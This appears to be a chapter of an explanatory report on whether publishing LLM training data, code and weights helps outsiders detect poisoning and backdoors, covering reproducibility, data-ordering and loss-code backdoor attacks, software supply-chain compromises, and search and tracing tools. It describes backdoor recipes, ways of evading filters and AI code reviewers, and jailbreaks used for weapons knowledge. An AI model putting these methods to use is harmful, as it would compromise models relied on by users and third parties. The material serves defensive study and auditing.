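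## The case that publication alone proves little about a trained model

Publishing a pipeline and showing it to chosen auditors both rest on the assumption that someone who studies the code and data learns something reliable about the weights. Zingg and colleagues, four researchers at ETH Zurich, dispute this for large language models. People who recommend fully open models often argue by analogy with open-source software, but the researchers think the analogy fails.

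Earlier critics of the comparison objected that developers published too little. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argued in *Open-Access AI* (2024) that "open source" is the wrong name for models such as Meta's Llama 3.2, partly because Meta published the weights but withheld the training data. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) likewise objects that weights alone don't provide the transparency that lets people audit and reproduce open-source software. A developer could answer these objections by publishing more, but Zingg and colleagues argue that the comparison fails even when the developer has published everything.

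They compare what outsiders can do with software and with models, not what outsiders usually do. In practice, software often falls short of this best case. Zingg and colleagues themselves cite a study that found no significant difference between open- and closed-source software in the number or severity of vulnerabilities.

### Rebuilding the model from its source

A user who doubts that a program came from its published source code can compile the code and compare the result with the program, bit by bit. Programmers call this a reproducible build. Not all software supports it yet, but where it works it takes little effort, and if the two match, people who reviewed the source code were also reviewing the program.

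Checking a fully open language model against its published code and data requires an expensive retraining, which would almost certainly give different weights because rounding makes a total depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which the machine rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different processors split them differently.

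An outsider can retrain part of a fully open model and check that the result comes close to the published one, but an approximate match doesn't rule out poisoning. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a backdoor may take only a few examples, so this check could miss them. A dishonest developer could therefore publish a clean dataset and train on a slightly different one. A malicious insider could also edit the finished weights, and nobody outside could prove that the published pipeline would have produced different ones.

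### Fixing a fault

An outsider can often repair a flaw in open-source software by changing a few lines. According to Nobel and colleagues, the outsider can offer the change to the project, as Intel and AMD regularly do for the parts of Linux that support their chips, or start a separate version, called a fork. Package managers and automatic updates then deliver the fix to users.

An outsider who finds a backdoor in a fully open language model has no simple fix. The outsider can fine-tune the model to drop the behaviour, or apply unlearning, a set of methods meant to make a model forget particular material. Zingg and colleagues consider both unreliable and note that they sometimes leave the fault better hidden. They think only retraining from scratch can make users certain that a fault is gone. Open data and an open pipeline let an outsider do this, which open weights alone would not, but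 the outsider has to pay for the training run.

Delivering the repaired model is also hard. People who run a model offline may never hear of the update, and people who have fine-tuned their copy may be unable to apply it.

Finding a backdoor without removing it is therefore less valuable, but users who know about it can still switch to another model. If they also know the trigger, they can block inputs that contain it. The mail provider, for example, could stop any message containing QX-4471 before it reached the spam filter.

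### Harm to people other than the user

A software flaw usually harms the people who run the software or their customers, so the people running it have good reason to install the fix. Each installation leaves attackers with one fewer target.

A language model can harm people who have never used it. Zingg and colleagues give the example of an attacker who gets past a model's safeguards, learns how to make a biological weapon and uses it on others. The attacker has no reason to install an update, and other users' updates don't protect the victims. The developer also can't recall weights once they are released. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats the public release of weights as the critical boundary because anyone can then copy, modify and redistribute the model beyond the developer's control. According to the *International AI Safety Report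 2026* (2026), safeguards are also much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones.

These arguments concern jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to give answers its developer trained it to refuse. They apply only partly to poisoning, because the victim of a backdoor is often the user. A company whose coding assistant writes security holes when a trigger appears in its input wants the repaired version as much as any software user would. The danger to third parties is also mainly a reason not to publish weights, so a developer that has already released them can largely set that danger aside when deciding whether to add the data and code.

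### Reading the model

Programmers write source code so that other people can read and maintain it. A reviewer can work out from the code what the program will do, which makes it hard for a dishonest developer to keep a hidden function in a popular program indefinitely. Even so, reviewers have missed some bugs in open code for years.

Outsiders can't read a language model in this way. Zingg and colleagues say that the training data is too large to inspect closely enough, even with automated tools, and that nobody can trace a clear link from the weights to the model's behaviour. An outsider who suspects a particular kind of fault can build a detector for it, but this takes expertise, and the detector may miss every other kind. Poisoners can also make faults harder to find. In some attacks that Zingg and colleagues cite, the poisoned text never appears word for word in the training data. In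 another, the attacker encrypts a harmful capability, which the model decrypts only when it encounters the trigger.

Zingg and colleagues acknowledge that this opacity may also hinder attackers, who can't be sure in advance what a poisoned example will do to the model. That is an obstacle for an outside poisoner, who may get only one attempt per model, but a dishonest developer can train, test the backdoor and try again.

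### Verdicts on the data, weights and pipeline

Zingg and colleagues conclude that publishing the training data does little to help outsiders detect a poisoned model, because a few bad examples can be enough to poison it and attackers can disguise them in several ways.

People who make this case say that publishing weights also proves little, although the evidence they cite is more favourable to publishing them than that. Researchers have shown that detectors can find poisoning by examining the weights or by only querying the model. Both kinds often fail when the poisoning has no trigger, as when a coding assistant writes insecure code in ordinary use. Detectors that only query the model also weaken the case for publishing weights, since users of a closed model can run them too.

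Zingg and colleagues find it unclear whether the benefits of publishing the training pipeline outweigh the risks. Outsiders can read the data-loading code and look for tampering with the selection or order of examples. But published filters are easier to evade, which they find especially worrying because filtering is one of the few safeguards that still works after a developer releases the weights.

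They also suggest a protection that an open pipeline might make possible. A developer could publish a timestamped hash of its dataset, then let a public source of random numbers decide which examples to train on and in what order. Suppose the mail provider commits to a pool of messages and the draw selects one in ten. A dishonest provider that wants about 50 scams in the training data must put about 500 in the pool, where reviewers are more likely to notice them. Outsiders would still need proof that the provider trained on the messages drawn.

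These verdicts are judgements based on other people's experiments. Zingg and colleagues did not measure how much each disclosure helps either side, and they ask future researchers to measure the risk each published component adds.

### Deterrence and false assurance

One reply is that publication can deter poisoning even if nobody ever finds any. A developer that publishes its data and code risks exposure, and even a small risk may be enough to deter it if a scandal would ruin the company. Zingg and colleagues accept that publication restricts a dishonest developer. It has to hide the fault from people who read the code, run statistics on the data and probe the weights, as well as from people who query the model.

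But they doubt this deters much. A software developer whose program doesn't match its source code takes a serious risk, because anyone can rebuild the program and compare. Without such a check, they argue, a model's developer has less to fear, and perhaps nothing.

It is also hard to prove who planted a backdoor. If an outsider finds poison in the published data, the developer can reply, perhaps truthfully, that it was already there when the data was collected. If reviewers have a 10% chance of finding a backdoor and then a 10% chance of proving that the developer planted it, the developer has a 1% chance of being held responsible. An established company might refuse to take even that risk, while a developer with no reputation to lose might accept it. An outsider who posts poisoned data anonymously has less to fear than either developer.

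Zingg and colleagues also warn that openness can give users a false sense of security. They imagine a country where a government auditor must approve every language model. The auditor might inspect the data and code, find nothing wrong and approve the model. If nobody can confirm that the weights came from that data and code, the auditor may have inspected some material the developer never used, yet the public will tend to trust the government's approval.

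The warning is reasonable, but Zingg and colleagues offer no evidence on how often users of open models drop other precautions. Secrecy can create the same problem, as Hall and colleagues argued about designers who feel safer because their methods are hidden. An auditor could also reduce the danger by stating plainly that nobody has verified the link between the data and the weights. The developer would not have to withhold anything.

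### Ordinary code and better tools

Another reply is that the pipeline is itself software, and Zingg and colleagues agree that the benefits of open source apply to its code. They cite research that found malicious code in the loading scripts of some models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Reviewers can flag such scripts if they can see them. The argument made by Zingg and colleagues therefore does little to weaken the case for reviewing training code, although a reviewer learns only what the code would do, not whether the developer ran it.

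The difficulties may also be temporary. Donaghy and colleagues made training exactly repeatable for OPEN-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights, at about five times the usual cost. Zingg and colleagues cite this work but say the method is not yet efficient enough for the largest models.

They name two developments that could change their view. One is a scanning method much better at finding backdoors in training data. The other is attested training at the scale of the most capable models, in which protected hardware signs a record of the code and data used and the weights produced. They expect such advances to make open data significantly more valuable, enough to favour publishing it.

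An auditor worried about outside poisoners as well as dishonest developers would need both advances, but neither advance would make a poisoned model easier to repair or recall.

### Small classifiers

The argument is about large language models, and much of it doesn't apply to a classifier that trains in minutes on a few thousand examples.

Outsiders can rebuild such a model cheaply. Repeating the count is enough for the spam filter, but a small neural network needs more care. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism, where a computation gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software, from reproducibility across different hardware. Most machine-learning frameworks offer a deterministic mode. If the developer publishes the settings, software versions and type of processor, an auditor can set up a matching machine and should get the same weights.

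A model can contain a backdoor even if retraining it from the published code and data reproduces the released weights exactly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves under cryptographic assumptions that, for some simple learning methods, a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor from people who have both the weights and the training data. The trainer does this by tampering with the random numbers used in training, so those numbers should come from a source the trainer doesn't control.

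A poisoned model is easy to repair once someone has found the poisoned data. The mail provider can delete the 50 scams and recount, though it still has to persuade anyone who copied the old filter to replace it.

Harm to third parties depends on how people use the model. A small classifier can't explain how to make a weapon, so the jailbreak example doesn't apply to it. But a bank's loan classifier affects applicants who had no say in choosing it. If poisoned data makes it reject sound applications from one district, the applicants may want it fixed more urgently than the bank does.

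A small training set is also much easier to read. At a minute per message, one person could read all 2,050 messages in about 34 hours. The reader might still fail to recognise the poison, since the spam that Nelson and colleagues wrote had correct labels and contained ordinary words. A small neural network has far fewer weights than a language model, but they still can't be read the way the spam filter's table can.

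When a small model is trained from scratch, full publication gives outsiders most of what they get from open-source software. But many developers of small classifiers take a large pretrained model and train only a final layer on their own examples. An auditor can repeat that last step in minutes. However, a backdoor in the large model may carry over into the classifier, and an auditor looking for it faces all the difficulties that Zingg and colleagues describe.

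## What reviewers can find in training code

Training code can let poison in by mistake, for example by downloading files without checking them. It can also create the poison itself if somebody has tampered with it. A reviewer who reads the source has a fair chance of finding both problems, since people write code to be read and there is far less of it than training data.

In 2023, the security company Trail of Bits reviewed YOLOv7, an academic program that detects objects in images and that companies use in products (Crighton, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023, *YOLOv7 Threat Model and Code Review*). Two consultants listed possible attacks and two others reviewed the code, for a total of four engineer-weeks. They found 12 problems and rated five as high severity, two as medium, four as low and one as informational.

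All five high-severity problems could let an attacker run commands on the user's computer. The problems that lead most directly to poisoned data were rated low. For example, YOLOv7's instructions told users to download the training images over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the same network could swap the images in transit. An auditor mainly worried about poisoning would have to rank the findings differently.

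The reviewers did not have time to check every part of the neural network against the papers that describe it. They found that the project tested the finished model but had no tests for individual pieces of code.

### Downloads without an integrity check

Suppose the mail provider trains its spam filter on files that partner companies host. Its data loader might look like this:

```
for address, label in read_list("sources.txt"):
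    file = download(address)
    messages = unpack(file)
    training_set.add(messages, label)
```

A reviewer should flag that the loader accepts any file it downloads. The provider may have inspected every file when it wrote the list, but the code never checks whether a file has changed since then. An attacker who takes over a partner's server or buys the partner's expired domain can add 50 scams to a file of legitimate mail. An encrypted connection wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker changes the file at its source.

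The repair is to record a hash of each file at the time of inspection and compare it with every later download:

```
for address, label, expected_hash in read_list("sources.txt"):
    file = download(address)
    if sha256(file) != expected_hash:
        stop("File has changed: " + address)
    messages = unpack(file)
    training_set.add(messages, label)
```

The loader checks each file's hash before unpacking it because a malicious archive can do damage as it unpacks. A mismatch stops the whole run. If the loader only skipped the file, an attacker could remove legitimate invoices from the training data by corrupting the file that contains them. The provider must also keep the list of hashes where an attacker can't edit it.

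A reviewer can test the loader by changing one byte in a copy of a file and running the program. The first version runs normally, and the second stops.

YOLOv7 had a similar weakness. If a dataset was missing, one function downloaded an archive from whatever address was listed in a configuration file and unpacked it. If the listed entry was not an archive's address, the function ran it as a command. Crighton and colleagues recommended limiting the permitted addresses or verifying the files before unpacking them.

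Stokes, England and Kane, in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, propose that dataset creators sign a manifest containing hashes of the data and labels. Suppliers of training software would do the same for their files, and the developer would check every manifest before training. These checks show whether files have changed since their creators signed them. They are awkward to use with datasets published as lists of web addresses, because web pages also change for legitimate reasons.

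### Filtering and labelling rules

A reviewer can ask what each condition in a filter is for. A line that deletes legitimate messages containing the word "invoice" would stand out, but one that deletes legitimate messages containing long reference numbers might look like a privacy measure, even if it removes nearly all the invoices.

A reviewer can't tell from the code alone how much data a filtering rule deletes, but can find out by running the rule on sample data and counting how often each common word appears under each label before and after filtering. For example, if a rule removed legitimate invoices from a spam filter's training data, "invoice" would become much rarer in legitimate mail, while most other words would keep roughly the same share.

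Labelling rules need a different test, in which the reviewer writes pairs of messages that differ in one detail, such as the supplier's name, and checks that the code gives both the same label. The test catches a rule aimed at one supplier only if that supplier's name is among those tested.

Some filters are trained models. For these, the code shows only that the pipeline loads a file of weights and deletes whatever scores below a cutoff. Reviewers can still count words before and after filtering, but they can't learn the filter's rule by reading the code.

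### The order of the examples

A model with a single weight shows why the order of training examples matters. Suppose the weight starts at 0 and each example moves it halfway towards that example's value. If the examples arrive in the order 0, 0, 10, 10, the weight ends at 7.5. If the two 10s come first, it ends at about 1.9.

Developers normally shuffle the training examples at random, so that no particular order dominates. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues studied what an attacker could do by controlling the shuffle in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021). They left every example and label unchanged. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, regrouping the examples cut a classifier's best test accuracy from about 90% to between 26% and 31%.

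A developer would notice a collapse like that, but the same researchers also planted a backdoor that was much harder to detect. They controlled which genuine photographs the model saw and when, and so taught it to respond to a trigger that appeared in none of them. In the most successful setting, the trigger worked on 91% of test images when the attacker could see the model during training, and on 68% when the attacker could not. When the trigger was added directly to the training images, it worked on more than 99%.

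The attack's success varied widely with the attacker's target class, and a second trigger never worked on more than about 34% of images. The experiments used small image and text classifiers, so they don't show how well the attack would work on a large language model.

Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because they check only the data and the model's accuracy. The data files still match their hashes and contain only genuine photographs with correct labels. The model with the 91% backdoor scored 78.5% on clean images, compared with 79.6% for a model trained in random order, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Training methods assume random sampling, but Shumailov and colleagues say developers rarely test or enforce it.

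A reviewer might see a data loader that reads the model's errors, or runs a second model, before choosing the next batch. Some legitimate training methods also choose examples by difficulty, so this doesn't prove an attack. A better test is to record the order in which the model received the examples and compare it with the order produced by repeating the shuffle from its seed (the number that starts the random-number generator). Counting how often each example appeared would also help, since the backdoor attack repeats some examples and leaves others out.

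The malicious code could be outside the training repository, in the operating system, the disk or the storage software, where someone reviewing only the published pipeline would not see it. The developer should therefore record the order of the data at the point where it enters the model. Shumailov and colleagues also want developers to show where their random numbers came from.

### The computation of the loss

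The loss is a number that measures how far a model's answers are from the right ones. Training adjusts the weights to reduce it, so the code that computes the loss helps determine what the model learns.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only the training code. Their altered code trained the model to do its normal task and also to give the attacker's chosen answer when a trigger was present. It created the examples containing the trigger in memory during training, so the data files stayed clean. They called the attack blind because the attacker never needs to see the data, the training run or the finished model.

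They tested it on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. A classifier trained from scratch was 65.3% accurate with or without the backdoor, which worked 99% of the time. They also trained a language model to judge whether film reviews were positive. The poisoned model gave a positive rating to 98% of reviews that mentioned the director Ed Wood, while its overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. Because the trigger is an ordinary name, a film reviewer who had never heard of the attack could set it off.

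The tests that developers ran at the time would not have caught code that tampered with the loss value. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov looked at three of the most popular code collections built on PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, and found that the tests checked the shape of the loss, such as whether it was a single number, but not its value. One reason is that exact values are awkward to test because results vary with the hardware.

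A small test with a known result would be stronger. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8, the standard loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. A test that checks for 0.22, with a small allowance for rounding, would usually fail if the code added a second goal to the loss. But an attacker can write code that stays inactive until training is nearly complete, and a short test might finish before then.

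Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose, and have built a prototype of, a defence that compares the whole chain of calculations behind the loss at every training step with a signed copy that an expert has approved. The defence relies on the attacker controlling only the loss code, so it would not protect against an insider who could also replace the signed copy.

Reading the code can also expose the attack. Reviewers should question a loss function that changes its inputs and runs the model on them a second time. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) says this code is hard to audit in practice, but its source for the claim is Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's own paper. The claim is plausible because large projects compute the loss differently for each task and dozens of people may edit the code.

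### Packages and model files

A training program also runs a lot of code that its developer didn't write. In *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues identify eight points at which an attacker could interfere with an open model, including the source repository, the packages it depends on, the training process and the website from which users download the model. They say that researchers have studied poisoned training data extensively, but that real attacks go well beyond it.

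Published training code includes a list of package names, usually with their versions. When IQT's *AI Assurance* team audited the FakeFinder system, it put every library and version in a table, looked up the known vulnerabilities and checked which ones an attacker could exploit. This finds old flaws, but a package that somebody tampered with recently won't be in a database yet. A list that includes a hash for each package is safer, because the installer can then reject a substitute. The reviewer can also build an important package from its public source and compare the result with the released version.

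Popular code may still not have been reviewed. Alpha-Omega audited popular open source AI projects and found weak security practices in projects that had gained tens of thousands of followers on the code-sharing site GitHub within months.

Model files can contain code as well. Many developers save models as pickle files, which can run commands when opened. Crighton and colleagues describe how such a file could steal a user's passwords and then load a working model, so the user would suspect nothing. Reviewers should look for code that opens pickle files from outside sources. Scanning tools can flag suspicious files, and developers can avoid the problem by using a format that stores weights without executable code.

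The scripts that prepare a model for use are worth reviewing too. YOLOv7 converts its models to another format for deployment, and reviewers at Trail of Bits produced an input for which the original and converted models gave different answers. In *Assessing the security posture of a widely used vision model* (2023), they warn that an attacker could use such differences to hide a backdoor that works only after conversion. Running both versions on the same inputs will expose ordinary differences but will probably miss a backdoor unless one of the inputs contains the trigger.

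### Three attacks on software packages

Attackers have tampered with packages that developers use to train models, or that run on the same machines. The table compares three cases.

| Package | How long the malicious version was available | How people noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch nightly, 2022 | Up to five days | PyTorch's developers learned of a malicious package | Stole files and system information |
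| xz, 2024 | About five weeks | An engineer investigated slow logins | Gave the attacker a way into some Linux servers |
| Ultralytics, 2024 | More than 12 hours | Users saw that the package differed from its source, and that it overloaded their processors | Mined cryptocurrency |

None of these cases was data poisoning, and no one has reported that any of them changed a model's behaviour. The attacks show only that an attacker can get code onto machines where people may be training models, and the YOLOv7 review did not involve an attack.

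The PyTorch case involved the nightly version, a daily build for people who want the newest features. PyTorch kept a package called torchtriton on its own server, and somebody uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. The installer used the PyPI package when both were available. PyTorch said it learned of the problem on 30 December 2022, and that anyone who had installed the nightly version on Linux since 25 December could have received the malicious package. That package collected login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. According to Wiz (2022), the uploader claimed to have had no malicious intent and to have deleted the data.

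The xz attack took much longer to prepare. The attacker spent more than two years contributing to xz, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux, and gaining its maintainer's trust. The first malicious version came out on 24 February 2024. On 29 March, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, revealed the backdoor on a public security mailing list after noticing that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than they should.

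Ultralytics publishes a library for training and running object detectors. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) dates an attack on the library to 4–7 December 2024. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the attacker first got in through the project's automated build process and later used a stolen PyPI access token. Four versions of the library contained malicious code.

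In all three cases, someone who read only the main public source would have missed an essential part of the attack. PyTorch's source named the right package, but users received a different one. The xz attacker hid part of the backdoor in the public repository as test files, but the script that activated it was only in the released archive. The Ultralytics package on PyPI contained code that was not in the source on GitHub.

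Public source code still helped expose the attack. Gooding (2024), in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*, reports that it was discovered after complaints about this mismatch, which users could see only because both versions were public. But openness did not prevent the attack, even though, according to Vumetric's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* (2024), someone had already reported the kind of flaw the attacker used to get in.

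These detection times are probably a poor guide to how quickly people would notice code poisoning. A cryptocurrency miner overloads the processor, and the xz backdoor slowed logins. The loss attack also slows training and uses more memory, but developers often don't know how long a run should take on their own hardware.

An attacker with access to the code could change it directly, without tricking a package installer. In *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins describes exercises in which his team at IBM changed a script in a client's code repository. The client's training system then fetched and ran the script, which let the team take control of the machine. The same access would let an attacker change a filter or a loss function.

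Reviewers may find a weakness that nobody fixes. Trail of Bits reported security problems to YOLOv7's maintainers on 10 July 2023 and tried several times to reach them, but received no reply. It published its findings on 15 November with the problems still unfixed. Both attackers and users could then read about the problems, and users could protect themselves by refusing outside data and model files.

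### AI-assisted review

Language models have made reading code much cheaper. A pipeline of 100,000 lines, at about ten tokens a line, is about a million tokens. The training data for the first Apertus model was 15 million times larger. A developer can afford to have a model reread the whole pipeline after every change.

In August 2025 DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. DARPA reported that the finalists found 54 of the flaws planted in open source programs and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. In February 2026 Anthropic said its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws in open source software.

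Neither result shows how well AI systems find code poisoning. Anthropic concentrated on memory errors, which are easy to confirm because they can make a program crash. A loader that never compares hashes and a tampered loss function both run without errors. An AI reviewer should still do well at spotting a missing hash check, because this flaw follows a familiar pattern. A harmful filtering rule is harder to recognise, since the harm may depend on data that the reviewer hasn't seen.

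Automated tools can also review packages. Socket, which published Gooding's article, advertises that Anthropic automated 95% of its reviews of outside packages with Socket's product. The figure is a vendor's claim about work saved, and it doesn't measure how many malicious packages the automated reviews missed.

Attackers can use the same AI models that reviewers use. An outside poisoner can use one to search a published pipeline for unchecked downloads, which used to take days of skilled work. A malicious insider can privately test a harmful change on an AI reviewer and rewrite it until the reviewer no longer flags it. This is easiest if the insider knows which model the company uses, so developers have a reason to use more than one and to keep some of their checks private.

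Defenders gain most when they scan the code and fix what they find before publishing it. After publication, their advantage depends on how quickly the maintainers respond, and AI tools can add to the maintainers' work. The developers of curl, a data-transfer program, stopped paying for reports of flaws in January 2026 after receiving too many worthless ones written with AI.

### Clean code and poisoned data

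Even a perfect review of the code doesn't check the data. If the 50 scams containing QX-4471 were already in the files when the mail provider recorded the hashes, the repaired loader will accept them and the spam filter will still learn to let messages with that string through.

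## What outsiders can find in published training data

A language model's corpus is too large for anyone to read, so outsiders have to search it with software. Their chances of finding poison depend partly on how much the corpus contains. Recent experiments suggest that attackers don't have to corrupt a fixed share of the data and need hardly any more poison for a larger model than for a smaller one. Auditors may therefore have little more to find in a larger corpus.

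### How many poisoned documents a language model needs

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They followed a common rule of about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest model was trained on about 260 billion tokens and the smallest on about 12 billion.

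The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after seeing the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Anthropic, whose researchers worked on the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says the team chose this behaviour partly because it shows up straight after pretraining. To measure a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, they would first have had to fine-tune the model to program.

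The team also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of data, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. They tested each model on 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is, and an increase of more than 50 meant the writing had visibly broken down.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

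According to Souly and colleagues, extra clean data might dilute the poison, but larger models also learn from fewer examples. Dilution seems to be weak, because doubling the clean data for a model of fixed size made little difference. This may be because clean data can't correct what a model has learned about a trigger that never occurs in it. In the spam filter example, if the mail provider adds 5,000 ordinary spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, the ratio for QX-4471 stays at about 0.02, because none of the new messages contains that string.

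The same pattern appeared in smaller experiments. Souly and colleagues resumed training a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights from a published checkpoint and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more of them when many arrived in the same batch, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of weight updates. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples required.

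These results don't establish that 250 documents would be enough to poison one of today's largest models. The researchers pretrained no model with more than 13 billion weights. They did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor. Anthropic says earlier researchers found it harder to poison a model into writing insecure code or bypassing its safeguards than into producing gibberish. An outside poisoner also has to get the documents into the corpus, which Anthropic considers a bigger obstacle than writing enough of them.

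### Searching a billion documents

Suppose a published corpus has one billion documents and 250 of them are poisoned. An auditor who reads 10,000 at random has about a 0.25% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document.

If the auditor had a detector that caught 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean ones, it would flag about 248 poisoned documents and about a million clean ones, so about one flag in 4,000 would be correct. The table compares this search with three others. All the numbers are illustrative.

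| Search | Clean documents wrongly flagged | Real flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion documents, 0.1% false alarms | 1 million | 1 in 4,000 |
| 10 billion documents, 0.1% false alarms | 10 million | 1 in 40,000 |
| 1 billion documents, 0.001% false alarms | 10,000 | 1 in 41 |
| 100,000 documents on one subject, 0.1% false alarms | 100 | 5 in 7 |

The results from Souly and colleagues suggest that poisoned documents get harder to find as the corpus grows. If the corpus grows tenfold and the attacker still needs only 250 documents, an auditor has to check ten times as many false alarms for each poisoned document found.

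Although only one flag in 4,000 is real, the auditor doesn't have to check all million. Checking them all would take one person more than eight years of full-time work at a minute per flag, but an auditor who takes them in random order would reach the first real one after about 4,000 on average, or 67 hours. If that document reveals the trigger, a text search can find the others.

This example is optimistic about the detector. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting AI systems from tampering, says that many filters do well in controlled tests but discard too much good data at full scale. The 99% figure also leaves out a risk. One attacker's documents probably resemble each other, so a detector might catch nearly all of them or nearly none. The auditor also has to recognise poison on sight, but a page that breaks off into random characters might be either an attack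 or one of the many pages that a web crawler has garbled.

The same detector is more useful before training, when a developer can delete everything it flags without checking any of it. This would remove 0.1% of the clean documents and leave two or three poisoned ones, far fewer than the 100 that failed in the experiments. Outside auditors usually see the corpus after the developer has trained the model, so removing the documents they flag can protect only the next model.

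Banerjee and Aarne are less hopeful about filters, because an attacker can post more poison to make up for what a filter removes. They imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens and a filter that catches 99.9% of poison with no false alarms. The attacker would then have to plant 287 million tokens, which is only 0.00029% of the corpus. But the filter still makes the attack considerably harder, because the attacker needs about 250,000 documents instead of 250, and posting that many similar pages is much more likely to attract attention.

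An auditor who knows the trigger can search the data for it and doesn't need a detector. A search for QX-4471 would return only the 50 scams. A search for an ordinary name, such as the film director's name in the loss-code attack, would also return every genuine page about him, and the auditor would have to work out which pages somebody had planted. Auditors usually don't know the trigger in advance, but if a user reports that a model behaved strangely, an auditor can search the corpus for each unusual string in that user's input.

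**If the auditor knows the suspect behaviour,** they can search only the documents on that subject, as in the last row of the table. The row assumes that these 100,000 documents include all 250 poisoned ones and that the detector is just as accurate on this smaller set. The detector would probably be less accurate, because clean pages on the same subject look more like the poisoned ones than random pages do. Banerjee and Aarne call this search an open problem, but an easier one than general filtering, since few behaviours may be bad enough to be worth looking for.

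Anthropic describes poisoning as somewhat "defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned samples before the defender inspects the data and the model. Publishing the data strengthens this advantage because anyone can run a better detector on the same files years later, and the poisoner can't revise them. These benefits don't apply to data published only as a list of web addresses.

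### Search and tracing tools

An ordinary program has to read the whole corpus to find a phrase. The search engine infini-gram instead uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Every occurrence of a phrase such as "QX-4471" is therefore next to the others in the list. To find them, the program checks the middle entry, determines which half they are in, and repeats the process on that half. Searching a corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens takes about 42 steps.

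Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, used this engine to trace a language model's answers back to its training data. For one version of Ai2's Olmo 2, the tool searches all 3.2 billion training documents. It works in five steps:

1. It finds the longest passages in the answer that also appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps about one passage for every 20 tokens of the answer, favouring long passages with rare words.
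3. It fetches up to ten documents for each passage.
4. It merges overlapping passages and repeated documents.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely their words match the user's question and the answer.

On 98 real conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the main steps took about 4.5 seconds per answer.

If a poisoned model recommends a fake pharmacy in words it learned from planted pages, OLMoTrace could lead an auditor to those pages within seconds. It would do much worse on the gibberish backdoor, because random output is unlikely to share a long passage with any document. The trigger would be in the user's question, which the tool uses only for ranking, so the auditor would have to search separately for any unusual strings in it. When a passage appears in more than ten documents, OLMoTrace picks ten at random and may leave out the poisoned one.

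Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code whose variables and functions had been renamed. For passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranks. Each new name interrupts the match and leaves short fragments that many documents share. If a model paraphrased the poisoned examples it was trained on, its output would be hard to trace back to them for the same reason.

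Liu and colleagues warn that a match between a training document and a model's answer doesn't show that the document caused the answer. Researchers investigate causes with influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if a particular example had been given more or less weight in training.

In the spam filter, an auditor can measure a message's influence by deleting it and recounting. Deleting one of the 50 scams raises the ratio for QX-4471 by about 2%, while deleting a clean legitimate message lowers it by about 0.1%. No single scam matters much, because the other 49 have the same effect on the filter, but a ranking by influence would put all 50 at the top.

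For a neural network, influence functions estimate these effects from gradients, which describe how the model's error changes as each weight changes. Liu and colleagues consider this too computationally demanding for trillions of tokens. An auditor could instead use text search to find a few hundred suspect documents and test only those. If the developer has published checkpoints and the rest of the training state, the auditor could resume training with and without those documents and see whether the behaviour appears, much as Souly and colleagues resumed Pythia's training to plant a backdoor.

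### Medical misinformation in The Pile

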